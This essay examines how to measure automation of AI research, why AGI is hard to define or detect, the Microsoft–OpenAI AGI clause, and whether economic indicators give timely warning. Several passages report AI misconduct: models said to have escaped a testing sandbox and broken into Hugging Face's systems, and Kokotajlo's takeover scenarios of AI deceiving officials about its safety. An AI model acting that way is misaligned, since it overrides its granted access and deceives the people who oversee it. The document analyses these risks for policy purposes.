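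The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier (2026)*, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the heaviest users at OpenAI spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. The median researcher's use had risen to $2,400 a day, from about $600 in mid-August.

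The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to AI, not of all AI research. If a researcher has ten tasks of equal size and gives five to agents, which finish two, the agents' success rate is 40% but they have done 20% of the work. If the researcher grows more confident and hands over the other five, which are harder, the success rate may fall even though the agents are doing more. The 46% also covers only tasks of two to four hours. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

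Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions about long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Applying this threshold would require someone to define what the 50% measures. OpenAI sorts its agents' output into six phases that Epoch AI developed: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents wrote more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. If the measure counts hours or lines of code, AI may pass 50% while people still make every important decision.

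### Self-reports and trials

Another method is to ask researchers how much faster they work. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answers implied that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

There is good reason to distrust such answers. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) later reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence,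 citing the small sample, the wording and its own research on such surveys.

The 2025 result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers, because the tools are now much better. It still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, since people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hindered them. METR has since found the trial hard to repeat because many programmers no longer want to do any of their tasks without AI.

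One way around this problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

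This is better evidence than a survey, and it shows progress between two models released in the same year. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The pilot also had only one task, with a result that can be timed, so it favours the kind of work AI does best.

Research benchmarks test AI systems working without human help. Kwa and colleagues included seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish a success rate, but a system that can complete any of them is far more capable than the "intern" who needs constant supervision.

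### From faster work to faster progress

Faster coding is only one of the things a laboratory needs to build better models. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 55% of the original time (50% + 5%), so they work 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their speed unless they changed how they work. They may also spend much of the saved time waiting for experiments, because the company has to divide its computing power among them.

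OpenAI accepts this point. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month on record, but the company's computing power had also grown. It expects overall progress to lag behind these counts because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's effort.

So it would be best to measure progress itself. METR tried to do this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit of automated research at a leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably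 explained most of the acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than a doubling of research labour. A simplified version of the argument starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If each contributed half of the progress before, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

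√(*L* × *K*)

If *K* stays the same, tripling this rate requires nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first.

This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the staff figure is an informal self-report and the other estimate rests on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. If computing power matters more, AI would have had to multiply labour by much more than ten to produce the same doubling, which makes another explanation of the doubling more likely.

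In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power would already have prevented any large gain from AI labour. It doesn't rule out a limit that starts to matter later. Davidson also suspects that some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through gains from reinforcement learning. Whether automated research would lead to a rapid takeoff depends heavily on these limits.

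### Companies as the source of the evidence

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material. METR also acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

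The public evidence for acceleration is weaker. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included.

Companies also have mixed motives in measuring themselves. A high figure for automated research impresses investors, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public that autumn. But it also makes regulation more likely, so a company might prefer a measure that stays low. OpenAI at least argues that the law should require all leading companies to track and publish their progress. Sarma and colleagues agree that the laboratories are best placed to measure it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They recommend standard measures that companies could share, since a company that publishes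 alone may fear giving its competitors an advantage.

### An alarm for something other than AGI

A system could automate AI research without being AGI. Researchers do most of this work on computers, and many of its results can be measured, for example as a lower error rate or a shorter running time. Developers can therefore train AI on such work far more easily than on teaching a class or settling a quarrel between neighbours. The result might be a system that excels at research engineering but cannot organise the decoration of a bathroom. It would not meet any definition of AGI that requires a wide range of mental abilities.

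People who watch research automation can accept that it doesn't measure generality, because they want an early warning more than a definition. A narrow system that can do the work of an AI laboratory may help to build a general one next, and a government that waited for the general system would have missed its best warning. The warning could also be false, because computing power may turn out to limit progress, and then AI might do nearly all the research without general AI arriving much sooner.

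AI could also become dangerous while it is still a mediocre researcher, for instance by running cyberattacks on its own for days. Time horizons on cybersecurity tasks would give better warning of this, so they are worth tracking alongside progress in automated AI research.

Deciding when to sound the alarm is harder. The share of tasks that agents finish alone is rising gradually, with no obvious change at 46% or 50%. The largest change may come when AI can also decide which research is worth doing, since a laboratory would no longer have to wait for people to choose the next project. METR's staff rejected every test that the models designed in November, so AI had not reached that point. But taste in research problems is hard to score, and a laboratory might need months of results to find out that a model's taste had become better than its researchers'.

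## The view that there is no single threshold to detect

An alarm for automated research requires someone to choose a point on a gradual rise, such as when AI does half of all research work. Some researchers think AGI has a worse version of this problem. In their view, AI can keep improving and greatly change the world without ever passing a point at which it becomes general or starts to matter. If they are right, better tests won't help people who are waiting for AGI to arrive, because there will be no such event to detect.

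### No explosion to observe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb because AI companies pursue AGI much as the Manhattan Project pursued the bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone because its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and it soon affected the war and relations between states. By contrast, they think that no level of AI ability has special significance, so there will be nothing to observe, and that large effects will come only as people slowly adopt the technology. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI in private companies and the knowledge spreads quickly.

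Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability marks the point at which people lose control of AI. This is their answer to the concern that AGI would threaten human control from the day it exists. They separate capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on the accounts, equipment and permissions that people give the system. A model that can operate banking software perfectly can't move money until somebody connects it to a bank. People can therefore keep even a very capable system as a tool.

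This is the weakest step in their argument. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped during testing from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had not given them that access. A system that is good enough at finding security flaws can increase its own power, so people control the step from capability to power only while their barriers hold. But the incident doesn't make AGI a useful threshold, because the models needed skill at breaking into computers, which they could have had even if they were very bad at most other jobs.

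Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can identify AGI only in hindsight. Some definitions refer to its effects on the world, as OpenAI's Charter does with "most economically valuable work". They call it a category error to test for this in a laboratory, since whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients. Other definitions refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands causes, which is very hard to observe. Most refer to test scores, which developers can raise without making anything useful. Scores can show early on that a system meets such a definition, but they reveal little about its effects, which people can observe only after they have happened.

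That conclusion is too strong if the question is what a system can do. A vaccine can work before anyone outside a trial has received it, and the trial can show this. In the Tern story, the company's trials showed in 2029 that Tern could do office work, regardless of what customers later did with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no trial reproduces the complications of a real workplace closely enough. That may well be true of today's trials, but testers can improve them.

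They make an exception for AI that could improve itself without limit. They accept that its effects might come in jumps, and they think early warning of this is important. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't describe self-improvement, so a system could be AGI and be far from improving itself, or the reverse.

### Definitions that come apart

Nobody had to choose between definitions of AGI while meeting any of them seemed decades away. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares the term to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance but has no clear edge from inside. AI's abilities are uneven, so it can meet some definitions years before others. If it had progressed smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met them all at about the same time.

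Suppose that AI reaches human level at recalling facts in 2022, at mathematics in 2025, at programming in 2026, at judgement in 2031 and at learning on the job in 2036. AGI then arrives in 2026 if the definition requires most of these abilities, and in 2036 if it requires all of them. If AI had instead reached human level in all five between 2029 and 2031, the two dates would be at most two years apart. These years are invented, but people do disagree about the date. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that it could arrive in five years.

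Toner would stop using the term "AGI" and name the milestone that matters in each case. Someone worried about an explosion in AI progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about permanent job losses could talk about AI that adapts as readily as people do.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. He or she draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that some concepts are "essentially contested". Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still disagree on whether it is a true democracy, because calling it one also praises it. "Intelligence" similarly combines a description with a judgement about which abilities deserve respect. Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit with Gallie's account, but predicts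 that evidence of new abilities will not settle the dispute by itself.

To illustrate this, Aguilera Briones tests one claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. It passes if AGI means good performance on tasks, but fails under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's standard of efficient learning. If AGI means replacing workers, the claim is undecided because there is too little evidence that AI has replaced any. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the point but doesn't prove it.

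New evidence has already weakened part of this argument. The verdict on efficient learning relied on a set of puzzles. The best competition entry in 2025 solved 24% of them, but by September 2026 AI had reached nearly the maximum score on the harder games that followed. Evidence can therefore change individual verdicts, and if a system met every family of definition, there would be little left to argue about. The concept is most contested when a system meets some definitions but not others, as is the case now.

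Aguilera Briones also points out that whoever sets the definition decides when people can say that AGI has arrived. That decision can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation, so Aguilera Briones asks who wrote a definition, who profits from the result of applying it and who may revise it.

### General over which tasks?

A mathematical version of the argument comes from Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar defines a system's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks, which says how often each task comes up. For a finite list of tasks, if task *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the total and the system scores *sᵢ* on it, its generality is

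*G* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

If a system scores 95% on office tasks and 20% on household repairs, its overall score, *G*, is 87.5% when nine tasks in ten are office tasks, but 57.5% when the two kinds are equally common. With a pass mark of 80%, the system counts as general only in the first case. The result also depends on how much time, memory, computing power and outside help the system gets. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that leaves these things out is undefined rather than false.

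People, too, are well adapted to the tasks of their own surroundings but fail at others, such as adding up a million numbers. Majumdar therefore regards "human-level" as a sociological comparison rather than a mathematical property.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, because of "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance suddenly collapses. How worrying this is depends on the kind of change. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and somebody replaces a share *ε* of the tasks with ones the system always fails. If the replaced tasks were typical, its score falls from *s* to about (1 − *ε*)*s*, so a system that scored 97% fails only after about 7% of the tasks have changed. A tiny change of this kind would fail only a system right at the pass mark. But a small change can also affect every task slightly,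 for example if all customers start sending photographs of their documents instead of typed text. A system that can't read photographs could then go from 97% to nearly zero. Testers have to look for such weaknesses, because the average score on the old tasks won't reveal them.

Majumdar's last result is that no computer program can correctly certify AGI in every case. The argument resembles Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what programs do. This rules out a perfect certificate but not good evidence. Rice's theorem also rules out a perfect detector of faulty software, and companies still test software. A tester who draws 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed distribution and sees the system succeed at 900 can be fairly confident that its true success rate is within two percentage points of 90%. The mathematics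 is thus a good reason to state which tasks are meant, but people can still choose, say, the paid office work of 2020 and test for that.

### A contract that depended on the answer

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a clear definition of AGI because their contract depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

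The public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which has no test or pass mark. OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI, since it could then keep its best technology to itself, and Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. Each side could have defended its preferred date because the definition uses a word as loose as "most".

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI more exactly. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

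This version would have identified a very profitable product. A system that only designed medicines might pass, while a fully general one might fail because competition between companies selling equally good AGI could push prices down until none of them made much profit. Since the test was based on what the systems were able to earn, OpenAI might have claimed success from a forecast alone. If the companies had waited for actual profits, OpenAI could have delayed them by spending more on research, and Microsoft could have affected them through what it charged OpenAI for computing power. The test makes more sense as a commercial term, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until its investment could pay off in full.

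Under the third version, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Confirmation by the panel would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, although the payments would be spread over a longer period. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032 in either case.

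The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too soon, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, for example to avoid regulation, the panel would not have exposed it. The announcement didn't say who would choose the experts or what standard they would apply, so the side with more influence over those choices could have shaped the verdict.

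On 27 April 2026 the companies announced new terms. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The companies had tried to identify AGI by a definition, a sum of money and a panel, but eventually used calendar dates instead. The change illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, although the companies may simply prefer fixed dates because they make planning easier.

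### The claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause ended. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on this model as the arrival of AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

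OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is no single, observable moment when AGI arrives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all." He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Spyglass.

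Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra's training, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). Marcus also complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, using a definition about building a billion-dollar company (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). AGI could not have arrived on both dates, so either his definition had changed or he was not using one. On the day of Huang's second announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

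Researchers disputed the claim on different grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim by. The Next Web reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

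Musser found in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that even the pioneers of the field disagree about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that it came with the first large language models, since a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On that view, generality and skill are separate, so an early chatbot could be general and bad at nearly everything. Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every detail of what Astra did in a demonstration and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

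### What nobody had tested

The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with tests proposed over the decades. In its review, dated 10 September, the society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or standard of evidence. OpenAI had reported scores for Astra in mathematics, science, programming, computer use and professional work. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and lower on several others. But nobody had directly evaluated it on some other dimensions that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

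For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. The society also lists Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra would need a robot body to attempt it, and the body might be what caused a failure.

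The review also discusses which system a claim of AGI refers to. OpenAI announced that month that AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. Crediting Astra with the best results of several models would make it look more general than it is.

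The society included a newer test because Marcus had cited it in reply to Huang. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he pays $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus pays $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. They describe three levels of difficulty, which seem to follow the order in which they list the tasks.

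| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot and jokes of a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

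These rules settle several things that most definitions leave open. Judges chosen by both sides determine what counts as success and may take months to decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. Each task should require no more than roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet excludes physical tasks because neither side wanted it to depend on progress in robotics.

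Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because hardly any human could pass. Only six tasks are easier than the hardest four, so a system must complete at least two of those four. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and adds that Marcus had earlier helped write the ten-ability definition, whose standard is one well-educated adult. Astra's results on puzzle games and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggest it might manage the video games and the proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof might also count as a Nobel-standard discovery, but another model found it.

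### The case that AGI is already here

Before Astra existed, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Erika Johnson summarises the comment for the university. The four scholars argue that AGI need not know everything or be able to do every mental task, since no person meets that standard. It also need not work like a human brain or exceed one. Nor does it need a body, since Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

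Chen and colleagues judge machines as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence. The first level is ordinary conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second level is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which almost no one achieves. They find that leading models meet the first two levels, and conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models.

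The 73% figure also matters for the argument about thresholds. It is far higher than Turing predicted, and people still argued about AGI after a machine had passed what was once the most famous test of machine intelligence.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the comment changes the meaning of "AGI". In their reading, the term's originators wanted reliable competence in new and varied situations, which high scores on known tests do not show. They add that different processes can produce the same answers. In one study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but remained confident when there was little evidence and people withheld judgment. A tester who looked only at the ratings would have missed this difference, which would matter as soon as the model had to judge an unfamiliar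 source.

The reply's dismissal of AI's results in mathematics has also aged badly. It describes them as fast recombination of known techniques on isolated problems, some of them merely obscure. A few months later, OpenAI announced its model's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a major and well-known problem.

The rest of the dispute is mostly about where to set the threshold. The Hawking example would also cover a person with severe amnesia, who is still intelligent in the ordinary sense but would score zero for storing memories on the ten-ability scale. Chen and colleagues can reasonably call such a mind general, but an employer who needs someone to learn a job over several weeks can just as reasonably say that isn't what they meant by the word.

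### Clear cases on both sides of a vague line

Some thresholds still make sense for a system with a jagged profile. For example, "at least as good as the best experts at every mental task" is a definite condition, which the system meets once there is no task left at which it is worse than the best experts. People still have to agree on a list of tasks, as Majumdar's argument requires, but once they have one, the condition has a yes-or-no answer.

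This threshold is a sound way to define AGI but a poor way to get early warning of it, because AI may cross it only long after becoming able to automate research or break into well-defended networks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect transformative effects long before AI matches people in every respect.

Cotra makes a different complaint in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, writing that the term "practically begs to be watered down" because today's models are fairly general, fairly intelligent and improving fast. A weaker definition brings the date of AGI forward and makes the progress that follows look slow. Suppose two people both expect AI to automate all scientific work in 2031 and to become vastly superhuman in 2032. One reserves "AGI" for the 2031 system and predicts a one-year takeoff, while the other calls Astra AGI and predicts a six-year takeoff. They agree about every event,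 but a minister who heard only "AGI is here and takeoff takes six years" would see much less reason to hurry. Cotra also observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are often forecasting a milder version of it.

Cotra's alternative milestone is a self-sufficient population of AI systems. If every human suddenly died, these systems could keep the power stations running, mine raw materials, build new chips and keep copying themselves indefinitely. Cotra wrote at the start of 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Few people who say that AGI is already here would say the same of this milestone, so using it makes clearer where people disagree than using the word "AGI" does. Reaching it depends partly on deployment, since capable systems would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations. Its threshold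 is also unclear, because for a while it may be hard to tell whether AI could replace the last few people doing this work.

The lack of a precise threshold is much less of a problem than critics of the term "AGI" suggest. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, was not AGI. Systems that could run every laboratory, company and power station without people would be AGI on almost any definition. The system people argued about in September 2026 was somewhere in between, and their disagreement shows only that nobody can name the exact day AGI arrives.

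Governments often draw exact lines through gradual changes. A voting age of eighteen is useful because everyone can check it and it falls in roughly the right place, even though people do not mature on a single birthday. A line for AI can work the same way if it is close to the point where a specific danger begins. Axios reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety tests and limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and no comparable decision depended on whether Astra was AGI.

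## The argument that late indicators leave too little time

OpenAI could slow Astra's release because its own tests had shown the danger before the model had any customers. A government that relies on growth or employment figures gets its evidence much later, and some people argue that by then it will have lost the chance to use it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The indicators that would convince almost everyone appear only years after AGI exists.
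2. A government that has made up its mind needs further time to put a measure into effect.
3. People may lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI within a few years of AGI's arrival.

It follows that a government that waits for the most convincing indicators may act too late.

Whether it does depends on three lengths of time. Suppose that an indicator appears *L* years after the capability, and that policy time, from the decision to act until the measure takes effect, is *P* years. The point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk, comes *H* years after the capability. Acting on the indicator works only if

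*L* + *P* < *H*

*L* is negative for an indicator that moves before the capability exists. In the Tern story, employment fell 17 years after the company finished the system. A government that waited for employment to fall and then needed two years to act would succeed only if *H* was more than 19 years.

### Where the years go

For an economic indicator, *L* has three parts. Companies take *D* years to adopt the technology widely enough to change output or employment, statisticians take *S* years to publish reliable figures, and the people who decide take *A* years to agree on what the figures mean:

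*L* = *D* + *S* + *A*

Diffusion, *D*, is probably the longest. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is less than 10. Growth could speed up before AI does half of these jobs, so *D* may be shorter than his gap.

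Statisticians usually publish figures within months, but they can later revise them by large amounts. In February 2026 the US Labor Department cut its count of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Agreeing on what an indicator shows can take longer than publishing it. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a comparison by Torsten Slok, the chief economist at Apollo Global Management, of five measures of how exposed a job is to AI. Two use records of what workers do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The others use the judgement of human experts, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The five measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs people most often describe as at risk. Two ministers using different measures could therefore disagree about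 whether AI explains the same employment figures.

Suppose that diffusion takes 2 years, publication half a year, agreement 1 year and policy 2 years, and that the point of no return comes 3 years after the capability. *L* is then 3.5 years, and the measure takes effect 5.5 years after the capability, which is 2.5 years too late. If policy work starts instead when an indicator appears one year before the capability, the measure takes effect 1 year after the capability, 2 years before the point of no return. Even if people first spend a year arguing about the early indicator, the measure still takes effect a year before that point.

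In this example, the late indicator would still leave too little time even if statistics were published instantly. The measure would come two years late, or one year late if agreement were also instant.

The problem also grows during the lag. Suppose a company can run 1,000 AI agents, and that number doubles every six months. After a lag of 3.5 years, when people agree on what the indicator means, the company can run 128,000. After two more years of policy time, legislators who started with the 1,000-agent company in mind would have to regulate one with about two million.

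### Why control might shift before output does

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the third premise in 2020. He argues that the point of no return can come long before any machine is in charge. *The date of AI Takeover* gives the example of a superhuman system that its makers still keep locked up, at a time when nobody knows how to make such systems safe, competitors will soon release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. In another example, much weaker AI earns so much money that nobody has the political strength to slow it down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

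Kokotajlo's first argument against using economic output as a metric is that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI. He compares predicting AI from growth with predicting how much fuel people will burn from the trend in global temperature. The two effects may also depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI becomes able to run most offices and factories in 2030, but growth takes six years to respond. If AI becomes able to win political control in 2032 and needs only a year to do it, the point of no return comes in 2033 and the boom in 2036, even though the ability that led to the boom arrived first.

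Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the delay before growth might be the longer one. Speeding up the world economy takes new products, new factories, and AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be the power behind a political faction. An AI with bad goals might not even need to seize power. If its safety training had failed, it could persuade powerful people that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, and many respected people would probably be saying so already.

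Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios don't require an AI that acts independently. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use its latest systems to win the argument against people who take it seriously. Rival superpowers could keep their best AI off the market, so that economic output stayed normal while the technology advanced. Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be much easier than making the world rich. He notes that dozens of governments and other groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, but that none could noticeably speed up world growth. Research tools might also improve so quickly that by the time one generation of them had raised growth, a far more dangerous generation would already exist.

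Kokotajlo argues that having so many routes to a point of no return makes it more likely that at least one comes before the economic boom. But AI can also be useful in many ways, and some could raise output early, especially if AI speeds up product development. He replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that such AI could probably also do at least one of the dangerous things. The 30% is a guess, and the reply shows only that somebody could cause a point of no return by then, not that somebody would have.

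He is more convincing about what growth figures can fail to show. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is far too expensive for office work, but it is clever enough to persuade the government that its safeguards are good enough. The point of no return passes soon afterwards. Economic growth speeds up gradually as costs fall, and world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This would be a gradual takeoff by Christiano's test, but the growth figures would show it only after the point of no return.

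His historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output was apparently still on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Someone who tracked only output in 1700 would have seen nothing unusual, even though it was already very hard for anyone else to prevent European domination of the world.

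The precedent shows that control can change hands while output stays on trend. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Europeans conquered with ships and guns and their descendants grew rich with steam engines, whereas one AI system might bring both the power and the growth. Other signs can also give warning when output does not, as when people in Mexico learned that Cortés had landed. Kokotajlo himself says that nobody should rely heavily on such analogies and that other cases might support the opposite conclusion.

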